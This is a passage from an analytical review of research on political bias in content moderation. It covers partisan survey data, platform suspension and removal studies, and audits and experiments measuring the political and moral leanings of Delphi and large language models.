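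Some participants believed the headlines despite being warned that they were false. Averaged over both kinds of headline, Republicans rated about 26.5% as accurate and Democrats 18%. By a rough calculation, this difference could explain only about 4 of the 35 points between the parties in the share of headlines they wanted removed. Assuming nobody wanted to remove a headline they believed, Republicans would have wanted to remove about 38% (0.34 × 0.82/0.735) instead of 34% if they had believed as few headlines as Democrats did. Beliefs probably explain more of the gap on a real platform, because nobody tells users in advance which headlines are false.

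The wording of an annotation task could therefore greatly change how much the labels depend on the annotators' party. Suppose a project replaces a pool of annotators that is 75% Democratic with an evenly split one, and that support for each label is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as in the earlier estimates. The 35-point gap implies that about 9% of verdicts would change if annotators judge whether the platform should remove a headline, while the 8.5-point gap implies that about 2% would change if they judge only whether it is accurate.

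Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, studied a wider range of falsehoods. In late 2021 they gave 2,564 Americans 16 invented cases each of someone posting misinformation. Participants chose to remove 71% of the posts denying the Holocaust, 69% of those denying election results, 66% of those against vaccines and 58% of those denying climate change. On every topic, most Democrats chose to remove the posts. Republicans mostly left climate change denial up and were almost evenly split on the other three topics.

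Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to choose to remove a post, and 19 points more likely to choose to suspend the account, when the post had done serious harm. When the offence was a repeated one, they were 4 points more likely to choose removal and 17 points more likely to choose suspension. The poster's party made little difference.

Disagreement about facts could explain some of the party gap in these cases. Only 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump, compared with 84% of Democrats. Such disagreement is less likely to explain the gap over Holocaust denial, because only about 5% of participants rejected the historical facts, whatever their party. Most Republicans chose to remove Holocaust denial posts, but Appel and colleagues note that the parties still differed by 30%. The general party gap also remained when Kozyreva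 and colleagues looked only at people with accurate beliefs about the topic.

When Kozyreva and colleagues made participants choose between protecting free expression and stopping disinformation, 64% of Republicans chose free expression and 66% of Democrats chose stopping disinformation. About a third of each party made the same choice as most of the other party.

These preferences may not reflect lasting moral differences. Appel and colleagues point out that people may adopt them from party leaders, and that leaders of both parties have championed free speech at different times. Removal labels collected in 2021 could become outdated if the parties' positions change. Support for acting on misinformation may also depend on the measure used. *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) bases the finding in its title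 on a survey of 1,010 American social media users, which covered ten possible measures.

### What people want from AI systems

The Moral Integrity Corpus deals with chatbot replies, and people may not give a chatbot the same protection as a person. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. Participants rated how important four features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

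| Feature of the AI service | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Prevention of illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reduction of bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promotion of an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Supporters of the Democrats in the United States and of the Greens in Germany favoured all four features more than other people did. People who valued free speech highly also gave higher ratings to accuracy, safety and bias reduction, although such people tended to oppose moderation in earlier studies of social media. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the public may not regard AI output as equivalent to human speech.

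If so, a platform might meet less political resistance when it filters its own chatbot than when it removes users' posts. The survey supports this only weakly, because it listed broad goals without examples. Someone worried about bomb-making instructions and someone worried about insults to religion could both rate "harmful content" a 7 but want very different systems.

### Why removal rates can mislead

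American conservatives have long complained that platforms censor them. A higher removal rate for conservatives can't prove this, because the two sides may break the rules at different rates. Suppose left-wing and right-wing users each write 1,000 posts, and 100 of the left-wing posts and 200 of the right-wing posts break a platform's rules. The table shows how two invented moderation systems handle these posts.

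| | Left-wing posts | Right-wing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 100 | 200 |
| Permitted posts | 900 | 800 |
| **System A** removes, of those that break the rules | 80 | 160 |
| System A removes, of those permitted | 45 | 40 |
| System A's overall removal rate | 12.5% | 20% |
| **System B** removes, of those that break the rules | 80 | 85 |
| System B removes, of those permitted | 45 | 40 |
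| System B's overall removal rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |

System A removes 80% of the posts that break the rules and wrongly removes 5% of the others, whichever side wrote them. It still removes a much larger share of right-wing posts overall, because more of them break the rules. System B removes equal shares of posts from both sides, but only because it leaves up more than half of the right-wing posts that break the rules.

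Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, describe two standards that correspond to these cases. Independence requires equal removal rates:

P(M | left) = P(M | right),

where M means that the platform removes the item. Separation requires equal rates among items that are alike in every respect that could justify removal, such as hate speech. Writing J for those justifying features,

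P(M | left, J) = P(M | right, J).

System A satisfies separation but not independence, and system B satisfies independence but not separation.

Separation is the better test of equal treatment, but it requires someone to decide what belongs in J. Suppose different annotators had judged that only 100 of the right-wing posts broke the rules, and that system A had removed 80 of these and 80 of the 100 on which the two groups of annotators disagree. By the new annotators' standard, system A wrongly removes 120 of 900 permitted right-wing posts, or 13%, compared with 5% on the left. It has removed the same posts as before, but now looks biased against the right. The results of a study of unequal treatment can therefore depend on the politics of the people who labelled its data.

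### Suspended accounts on Twitter

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a *Nature* study by Mosleh and four co-authors. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared American election hashtags in October 2020, half of them #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

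The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The researchers judged quality using ratings of 60 sites from eight professional fact-checkers and, separately, from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. The difference appeared with both sets of ratings. It appeared even when only Republicans rated the sites, according to MIT Sloan, one co-author's business school.

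The researchers reached the same conclusion when they changed the raters' politics, which is a good check on whether the conclusion depends on those politics. The conclusion may not hold for individual posts, because people probably agree more easily about whole news sites, some of them known for fake news, than about a single ambiguous remark.

The study shows that a neutral policy against low-quality news could have produced a large gap in suspensions, but not that Twitter had such a policy. Twitter may have suspended many of these accounts for other reasons. *Examining Factors Associated with Twitter Account Suspension* (2021), another study of the period after the election, found that suspended users leaned right more often than left and used more curse words and slurs than other users. Mosleh accepts that the analyses do not rule out bias by Twitter. A direct test for bias would compare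 Trump and Biden supporters who had broken the same rules equally often.

The hashtag users were unusually political and did not represent Americans in general. But Mosleh and colleagues found similar links between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, with people from 16 countries.

### Vanished comments on YouTube

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson applied their two standards to 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos. They counted a comment as moderated if it was present in January 2018 and gone by June. They classified each comment as left-leaning or right-leaning by the politics of the video's publisher, so a liberal's insult under a conservative publisher's video counted as right-leaning.

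Comments disappeared more often under right-leaning videos, so their disappearance was not independent of the videos' political leaning. These comments also contained more swearing, and the videos had more dislikes. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each comment was to come from a right-leaning video, given its wording and the video's popularity, extremeness and accuracy. Among comments with similar estimates, they found no significant difference in how often comments disappeared under left-leaning and right-leaning videos.

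Some of these adjustments may make YouTube's moderation look less biased than it is. A video's dislikes don't show that the comments below it broke any rules. If liberals were quicker to dislike conservative videos and to report the comments on them, adjusting for dislikes could hide the effect of partisan reporting. Adjusting for whether a video is extreme or false raises the same problem. *Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019) found that comments on both kinds of video were more likely to disappear, but a polite comment under an extreme video doesn't break a rule against hate speech. The study also used a word list to detect swearing and hate speech, which can't distinguish a slur from a complaint about one.

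### Removals that users report

Users can describe removals that outsiders never see. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 Americans whether a platform had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with".

| Political view | Content removed | Account removed |
|---|---|---|
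| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |
| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |

After controlling for age, gender, race and other characteristics, conservatives were more likely than moderates to report both kinds of removal. The sample included only 29 very conservative people, so the figures for that group are uncertain. Transgender people reported content removals most often, at 46%, compared with 26% of people who were neither transgender nor non-binary.

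The question covers only removals that the user disagreed with. If 40% of both liberals and conservatives had lost content, but only 75% of those liberals and 85% of those conservatives objected, then 30% of liberals and 34% of conservatives would report a removal, which matches the table. Republicans are more opposed to removal in general, so part of the difference in reports could come from their views about moderation.

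In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues asked people what content platforms had removed, and analysed the answers of 207 participants who were conservative, transgender or Black. Of the 70 conservatives, 20% described losing content that the researchers classified as clearly false, often about COVID-19. Of the 66 transgender participants, 21% described losing posts that platforms had removed as "adult" although they followed the rules. Black participants more often described losing posts about racism or racial justice.

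Haimson and colleagues conclude that the content platforms removed from conservatives was mostly harmful, while transgender and Black users more often lost posts that were allowed or fell into a grey area. They based this on users' own descriptions of the posts, which they did not see themselves. All four disclose that they are politically liberal, and say they tried to limit the effect of their politics by classifying answers without regard to participants' politics. Having a politically mixed group classify the same descriptions would show whether the conclusion depends on who classifies them.

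### The policy changes of 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop working with independent fact-checkers in the United States and adopt a system like X's Community Notes (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025, *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" but gave no evidence, according to Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. Meta also loosened its rules on speech about gender and sexual identity.

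In Community Notes, users write notes explaining why a post may be misleading, and other users vote on whether each note is helpful. An algorithm publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This prevents one political side from publishing notes just by outnumbering the other, as it could in a majority vote.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes that X users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. Republicans had written 60% of the posts that attracted proposed notes. They had written 70% of the posts whose notes passed the vote, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. Other ways of inferring the posters' politics gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

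Republicans could have received more notes because they posted more, but in a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans had. The comparison is imperfect because people probably write notes mainly on widely seen posts, whereas most posts in a random sample reach few users. If note writers overlooked misleading posts by Democrats, the voting rule couldn't correct for that, because users vote only on notes that someone has proposed. Still, professional fact-checkers can't have caused the gap in notes, so replacing them with Community Notes is unlikely to produce equal numbers of warnings for each party.

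There is less evidence from after Meta's changes. In June 2026 the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate compared abuse of American politicians in the six months before and after them. WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) reports that comments that appeared to break Meta's rules on violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, and hate speech rose from 6,900 to 30,000. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Both could be right, since the number of hateful comments aimed at politicians can rise without hateful content becoming a larger share of everything on the platform. Neither claim shows whether Meta now treats left-wing and right-wing users more equally.

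Meta kept using fact-checkers outside the United States. *From moderation to chaos* (Cazzamatta, 2026) examined 2,053 fact-checking articles from eight European and Latin American countries and found that about 30% of the false posts they covered had disappeared.

### Decisions by software and by people

A political gap in removals could come from a trained model, from the staff who review its decisions or from users who report posts. None of these studies can separate the model's contribution from the other two.

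| Source | Action | Who or what took it |
|---|---|---|
| Mosleh | Twitter suspended accounts | Unknown mix of software and staff |
| Jiang, Robertson and Wilson | YouTube comments disappeared | Software and human reviewers, or the commenters themselves |
| Haimson and colleagues | Users reported losing content | By their own account, the platform in 68% of cases and a volunteer moderator or administrator in about 23%; some were unsure |
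| Renault and colleagues | X attached notes to posts | People wrote and rated the notes, and an algorithm selected them |
| Cazzamatta | False posts disappeared from Facebook | Facebook or the people who had posted them |

The study that counted abuse against politicians used an AI system to label comments for the researchers, not to remove them. Even on YouTube, where software usually selected comments for human reviewers to judge, the data show only that a comment was gone. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson recommend that platforms preserve the content they remove so that researchers and critics can examine the posts themselves when checking claims of bias.

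## Audits of trained models

An audit tests the model alone, unlike a study of platform records. Researchers give the model texts or questions and compare its outputs with a standard or with people's answers. Two audits tested Delphi, a 2021 model that gave everyone the same verdict on a given moral question. Later audits covered general language models of the kind that can moderate content from a written policy.

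### What Delphi learned from

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on 1.7 million examples of moral judgement. About 1.5 million came from the 292,000 rules of thumb in *Social Chemistry 101*. The rest came from short stories about moral choices, social media posts labelled for offensiveness, and everyday situations with an obvious answer.

One rule could supply several training examples. Delphi learned to agree with the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and to disagree with a version in which a program had changed "kind" to "rude". The researchers made 478,000 statements in this way, and about 1.2 million other examples that paired an action, often with added context, with a judgement of it. There were about five examples for every rule in the original collection, so the 1.7 million judgements contain far fewer than 1.7 million independent opinions.

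Delphi labels an action good, bad, or discretionary (up to the individual) and adds a short phrase. For example, it returns "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Given a moral statement, it returns agreement or disagreement.

Delphi was a research prototype, but a similar model could be used for content moderation. In the journal version of their paper (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Jiang and colleagues turned Delphi into a hate speech detector. With as few as 100 extra training examples, it beat the best comparison model by about 4% on one dataset and 6% on another. Any political lean in Delphi could carry over into such a detector.

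The journal paper also has a small test that touches on politics. The researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. It rejected some rights for Libertarians and Republicans, the only political groups affected, but also for wealthy people and beautiful people, so the apparent liberal lean may have another explanation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writers seldom mention privilege except to criticise it, and that the model may have picked up the criticism. Each group appeared in only 38 statements, so one or two odd answers were enough for a political group to count as affected.

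### Delphi and the moral questionnaires

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi several questionnaires that psychologists use with people, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Because Delphi can't answer on a scale from 0 to 5, they turned each question about moral relevance into ten statements and scored how often Delphi's output treated the consideration as important.

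The other half of the questionnaire, in which people rate how far they agree with moral statements, was harder to use with Delphi. Its answers agreed with every statement from every foundation and disagreed with almost every direct negation. To find any difference between the foundations, Fraser and colleagues added milder opposites, such as "Sometimes I can be ashamed of my country's history", and gave a point whenever Delphi's answer disagreed with one.

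On the first questionnaire, Delphi scored highest on care and fairness, followed by authority, sanctity and loyalty. On a second, its answers ranked personal autonomy above religion and community. On a third, its answers supported counting everyone's welfare equally, which American Democrats endorse more than Republicans do, and opposed the idea of harming some people for the greater good, an idea Republicans endorse more. Fraser and colleagues concluded that Delphi's morality resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, a group that probably did most of the annotation.

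They may be right, but the foundation ranking is weak evidence for their claim. Half of the ranking depends on words like "sometimes" and "rarely", which Delphi handles badly. Fraser and colleagues point out that it seems to treat "sometimes" as part of "always", whereas people usually take it to mean "sometimes but not always". Small changes in wording also had large effects. Delphi scored 3.5 out of 10 on whether religious tradition can make an action right, and 10 out of 10 when the question mentioned scripture instead.

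In the surveys by Graham and colleagues, people of all political views also rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals differed in how much lower they rated the other three moral foundations. A high ranking for care and fairness therefore doesn't single out liberals. Researchers would need scores from liberals and conservatives on the same adapted questionnaire to tell whether Delphi's gap between the two sets of foundations is as large as the gap among liberals, and Fraser and colleagues had no such scores.

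One of their predictions failed. They gave Delphi five stories about acts that are disgusting but hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. They expected Delphi not to condemn these acts, because people whose morality centres on harm and personal freedom were unlikely to do so in earlier research, but it condemned all five.

This may not show that Delphi gives weight to sanctity, because it also labelled 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. People had rated acts of this type 0.2 on average, on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. The most likely explanation is that Jiang and colleagues deliberately included manners as well as morals in the training data. A moderation system that made the same error would flag too many eccentric posts, whatever their writers' politics.

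### Delphi and party supporters

*Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) compared Delphi with people whose party was known, using ISideWith, a website where Americans answer policy questions to find out which party suits them. Rystrøm turned questions on 21 social issues, including abortion, same-sex marriage and the death penalty, into statements, each with three paraphrases. Delphi gave a probability for "yes", "no" and "neutral" on each statement.

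Rystrøm measured how well Delphi matched a group on an issue as

alignment = 1 − |*g* − *m*|,

where *g* is the share of the group that said "yes" and *m* is the model's share of "yes", taken from its output probabilities. If 80% of a group said "yes" and Delphi gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, the alignment is 0.9. A statistical model then estimated each party's average alignment relative to that of all the site's users, which was 0.61. The last column below converts the results into the average gap between Delphi and the group.

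| Group | Difference from all users | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 0 | 39 points |
| Democrats | +0.11 | 28 points |
| Green Party | +0.10 | 29 points |
| Libertarians | −0.06 | 45 points |
| Republicans | −0.14 | 53 points |

The figure for Republicans comes from the paper's main text. Its appendix gives −0.17, which would make the gap 56 points. With either figure, Delphi's answers were much closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

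People choose to use ISideWith, and its users are probably younger, richer and better educated than most Americans. Rystrøm accepts that this makes it hard to tell a skew in Delphi from a skew in the website's users. If the site attracts too many liberals, the average for all users moves towards the Democrats, which changes both parties' distance from that average. But the difference between the two parties stays the same, as long as the Democrats and Republicans on the site are typical of their parties. They may not be, since people who seek out a political quiz probably hold firmer views than most.

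A more serious difficulty is that Delphi's probability reflects how confident the model is that "yes" is the right label, not the share of people who would say "yes". Suppose 60% of all users, 85% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans say "yes" to a question, and a model is certain that the answer is "yes". It has identified the overall majority view, but its alignment is 0.60 with all users, 0.85 with Democrats and 0.30 with Republicans. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 would score 1.00, 0.75 and 0.70, respectively.

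A confident model will look partisan whenever one party is more united behind the majority view. Most of Delphi's answers were confident, so if most of the site's users took the liberal side of most issues, Delphi could have scored closer to Democrats than to the average user just by giving the majority's answer.

The wording of the statements adds to the problem, because all were affirmative and, by a rough count, "yes" is the more liberal answer to 17 of the 21. If 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans took the liberal side of every issue, a model that said "yes" to everything would have an average alignment of 0.62 with Democrats and 0.38 with Republicans. That gap of about 0.25 is the same as the gap between the parties in Rystrøm's main text. Delphi may well have a tendency to say "yes", since it agreed with every statement in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Reversing half of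 the statements, so that "yes" is the conservative answer as often as the liberal one, would show how much of the gap this tendency explains.

Rystrøm also tested whether Delphi was less certain about divisive issues. Each issue's division score was 4 × (share saying "yes") × (share saying "no"), which is 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a split of 90 to 10. The scores had no relationship with Delphi's uncertainty, but the test could easily have missed a weak one because there were few issues and nearly all were divisive. The average score was about 0.86, which corresponds to a split of roughly 69 to 31.

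Still, Delphi's training gives good reason to believe the result. Each example had a single label, with no record of how many people would have chosen another, and one of the datasets deliberately left out moral dilemmas. Many platforms would like to send the cases a model is unsure about to human reviewers, but with a model like Delphi, the posts that divide the public might never reach those reviewers.

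### Other possible causes of a liberal lean

Both audits suggest that Delphi's annotators gave it a liberal outlook, but neither had data on the annotators' politics. Fraser and colleagues relied on research showing that Mechanical Turk workers are more likely than the general population to be Democrats, and Rystrøm cited the workers' youth and the number of women among them. A probably liberal group of annotators and an apparently liberal model fit this explanation, but other causes could produce the same match.

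Delphi's answers could reflect both the text that its underlying language model had already learned from and the work that researchers did after its release. The public demonstration soon attracted criticism for racist and sexist verdicts. Jiang and colleagues collected 78,131 of the public's queries, most of them about gender, race or other identities, and paid annotators to correct Delphi's answers. They then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the corrections and the original data.

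In a 2022 revision of their original paper, Jiang and colleagues mention that the public demonstration was by then running Delphi+. Fraser and colleagues tested the demonstration, so they probably audited this corrected version. Crowd workers still supplied the new labels, but Delphi's developers had decided which topics needed them. That decision may account for some of the concern for fairness that Fraser and colleagues found in the model's answers.

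An early version of the Delphi demonstration responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", but the updated version that Fraser and colleagues tested responded with "It's acceptable". The original annotators' labels hadn't changed, so the reversal must have come from the update or from chance differences between two trained models. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal in all or most. Either response would have conflicted with the views of many Americans.

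### Language models and groups of annotators

General language models learn from far more text than Delphi did, and their developers usually say less about who labelled it. Auditors can still check whose judgements the models' outputs resemble. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) used the 400 rules of thumb from *Social Chemistry 101* that were each labelled by 50 workers. They asked 11 models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta how many people would agree with each rule, which was the same question the workers had answered.

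The five answer options ranged from under 1% to over 90%. For each rule, Galarnyk and colleagues counted how many steps, from 0 to 4, separated a model's answer from a group's most common answer. All 11 models' answers were closest to those of people under 40, and to those of people who had never married and had no children. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three to people earning under $30,000. They conclude that the models match younger and wealthier adults best.

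That conclusion needs some caution, because some group always comes out closest, even when the differences are trivial. Agreement among the workers was also slightly below chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.03), so the most common answer in a small group can easily be an accident. The format of the question also mattered a great deal. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were on average 1.7 to 1.9 steps from the workers' answers when it got the plain question, and 0.5 to 0.7 steps away when the prompt set out the options in a table.

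The study did not compare political groups. Although young Americans lean left, its data on age can't substitute for that comparison, because the models and the workers were estimating what other people think. A young conservative and a young liberal might give similar estimates of how many people disapprove of swearing even if they disagree about swearing itself.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, studied tasks closer to content moderation. They had three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash) label comments for toxicity or offensiveness and emails for politeness. The texts came from four datasets whose annotators had reported their gender and education. In three of the datasets, annotators had also reported their race. The researchers then estimated how likely a model was to give the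 same label as an annotator from each demographic group.

The estimates ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55, and the models did not consistently agree more with any one group. They agreed more with White annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with other annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the annotators was by far the best predictor of how often the models agreed with them. This is partly because a model can match only half of the annotators when they split evenly between two labels. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with language models need not worry much about under-representing particular groups.

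Their evidence is fairly reassuring for gender, race and education, but less so for politics, which they did not test. A model's judgements could match those of liberals on racist posts and those of conservatives on swearing, yet have the same average agreement with both groups. An audit of political groups would therefore have to report agreement separately for each kind of post.

### Severity ratings and moral foundations

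*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested 21 models from six companies on 116 one-sentence scenarios. In each scenario someone breaks a moral or social rule, and the model rates how wrong the behaviour is from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Kirgis compared these ratings with those Americans gave the same scenarios in a 2015 study. Rating these scenarios is closer to moderation than answering a questionnaire about abstract values, because a moderation system also has to judge how bad a particular act is.

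| Moral foundation | Example of a violation | Models' average rating compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Care | A boy laughs at an amputee on the subway | More severe |
| Fairness | A student copies a classmate's exam answers | More severe |
| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée to change her political party | More severe |
| Loyalty | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year | Less severe |
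| Authority | A girl takes the car after her father has forbidden it | Less severe |
| Sanctity | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it | Less severe |

The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did, but their severity ratings differed from people's in the liberal pattern seen in the surveys. The gap was largest for loyalty, which OpenAI's models rated especially low. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human ratings than the more capable ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

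Kirgis also reports that, for almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than smaller and older ones. If that is a general trend, companies that upgrade their moderation models could shift their standards unintentionally. But the evidence comes from two to six models per company, all from 2025 or earlier, and the trend may have reversed in more recent models.

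The human ratings may also come from an unrepresentative sample. Kirgis describes the sample as nationally representative, but Fraser and colleagues, who took examples of odd but harmless acts from the same 2015 study, describe its respondents as 330 people aged 18 to 40. If Fraser and colleagues are right, the comparison leaves out older Americans, who tend to endorse more of the foundations. The models would then probably differ from the whole adult population on loyalty, authority and sanctity by more than Kirgis found.

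Even with a perfect sample, models that are more liberal than the average American may not resemble American liberals. They might fall between liberals and the average, or give loyalty less weight than liberals do. Separate ratings from each political group would settle this.

Kirgis makes no claim about causes but offers a possible non-political explanation for the loyalty result. Scenarios about loyalty often set it against honesty, and developers train their models to be honest. A model that approves of an employee who speaks frankly about their employer's bad year may be putting honesty first. Differences between developers' models suggest that each developer's training plays a part, but that training includes written principles and automated feedback as well as annotators' labels, and an audit of outputs can't separate their effects.

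### Whether questionnaires predict behaviour

All of this assumes that a model's answers to moral questions reflect something stable that also affects its other outputs. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, using 17 models and three questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations.

In a first check of whether the answers were stable, rewording a question or changing the punctuation at the end of the prompt made little difference. Reversing the order of the answer options made much more, especially for small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, though it has little or no effect on people. A score that changes with the order of the options partly measures a preference for certain positions in a list.

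Then they compared each model's scores with its behaviour in a realistic task. For moral foundations, the task was giving advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the advice favoured each foundation. If the questionnaire worked as intended, models that scored high on authority should have been more likely to advise against defying authority.

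The models' questionnaire scores did not match their advice. For sexism and racism, models with lower scores even tended to show more of the bias in practice, such as recommending better neighbourhoods to White users than to Black users. Jung and colleagues conclude that researchers can't directly apply tests designed for people to language models.

With only 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link between moral scores and advice. The advice task also has weaknesses, since one model graded the others and the dilemmas may involve several foundations at once. But inferring a model's behaviour from its questionnaire answers requires evidence of a link, and Jung and colleagues found none.

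This weakens the audit by Fraser and colleagues most, since they used an altered form of the same questionnaire. Kirgis used concrete scenarios, which may work better, though Jung and colleagues object that these also have a fixed list of answers and don't resemble the way people use language models. Jung and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Pellert and colleagues in which older models stressed moral norms usually associated with conservatives. Evidently, using different models or a different way of getting answers can reverse the apparent political lean.

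A model that scores low on loyalty in a questionnaire won't necessarily leave up posts that insult veterans. An auditor can test this more directly by giving the model such posts, along with the platform's policy, and recording its verdicts.

### The companies' own tests

AI companies have also published political tests of their models. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI describes a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with slants from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults, including stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of an issue and declining to answer without good reason.

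OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral prompts and moderate bias in answers to emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had more effect than charged conservative ones. By this measure, its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. The company also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure includes responses about recipes and computer code, so it does not show how often bias appears when people ask about politics.

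Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained the same kind of request written from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay defending a health care law and one for an essay attacking it. A Claude model judged whether the tested model had answered one prompt as thoroughly and willingly as the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

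In both tests, the company chose the standard and one of its own models applied it. Publishing the method lets outsiders object to the standard or repeat the test with another grader. Small differences, such as those between the four highest scores in Anthropic's test, could easily depend on the choice of grader or prompts.

Both tests score answers to political prompts, not moderation verdicts. A model could write equally good essays for and against higher immigration and still flag angry posts from one side more often. The essay task tests how well the model presents each side's case, but moderation requires it to decide when a post is bad enough to flag.

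The results for Meta's models suggest that a model can come close to ordinary moral judgement without being balanced in its political writing. Meta's Llama models were among the closest to the human severity ratings in Kirgis's comparison, but Llama 4 had the lowest score for even-handedness in Anthropic's.

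## Experiments that change whose views a model follows

Researchers struggle to explain a model's political lean from audits because developers differ in their training text, annotators and instructions. An experiment changes one of these and holds the others constant, so a consistent difference in the model's verdicts must come from that change. The size of the effect may still be specific to the models and texts tested.

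### Changing the training text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether the politics of the general text a model is trained on, before it sees any labels, affects moderation. They took copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and trained each further on one of four sources: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They first filtered out text that a classifier judged hateful. They then trained every copy to detect hate speech, using the same labels and settings, and did the same for misinformation, so the copies differed only in the partisan text.

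Training on the extra text changed the models' answers to political questions. Feng and colleagues measured this with the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements. It scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian, each on a scale from −10 to 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, and neither longer training nor more partisan text pushed the scores to the extremes.

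Overall performance on hate speech barely differed among the four versions. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones, ranged from 88.3% to 88.8%. For misinformation, the left-leaning versions scored 87.8% and 88.6%, and the right-leaning ones 86.0% and 86.5%. The researchers found larger differences when they sorted the hate speech by its target.

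| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that training a model on left-leaning text makes it better at detecting hatred of minorities, and that training it on right-leaning text makes it better at detecting hatred of dominant groups such as men and White people. The evidence about minorities is more consistent. Both left-leaning versions were better than both right-leaning ones at detecting attacks on Black and LGBTQ+ people, but right-leaning versions had both the best and the worst scores for detecting attacks on men.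 Most of the differences are a point or two, so chance may account for some of them.

The misinformation detectors also made partisan mistakes. Both right-leaning versions failed to flag a false item about Donald Trump's claim that crime was reaching record levels, and both left-leaning versions failed to flag a false one about Bernie Sanders and the price of water in Flint, Michigan. The researchers picked these examples, but they fit the general pattern that models were more likely to miss misinformation from news sources on their own side.

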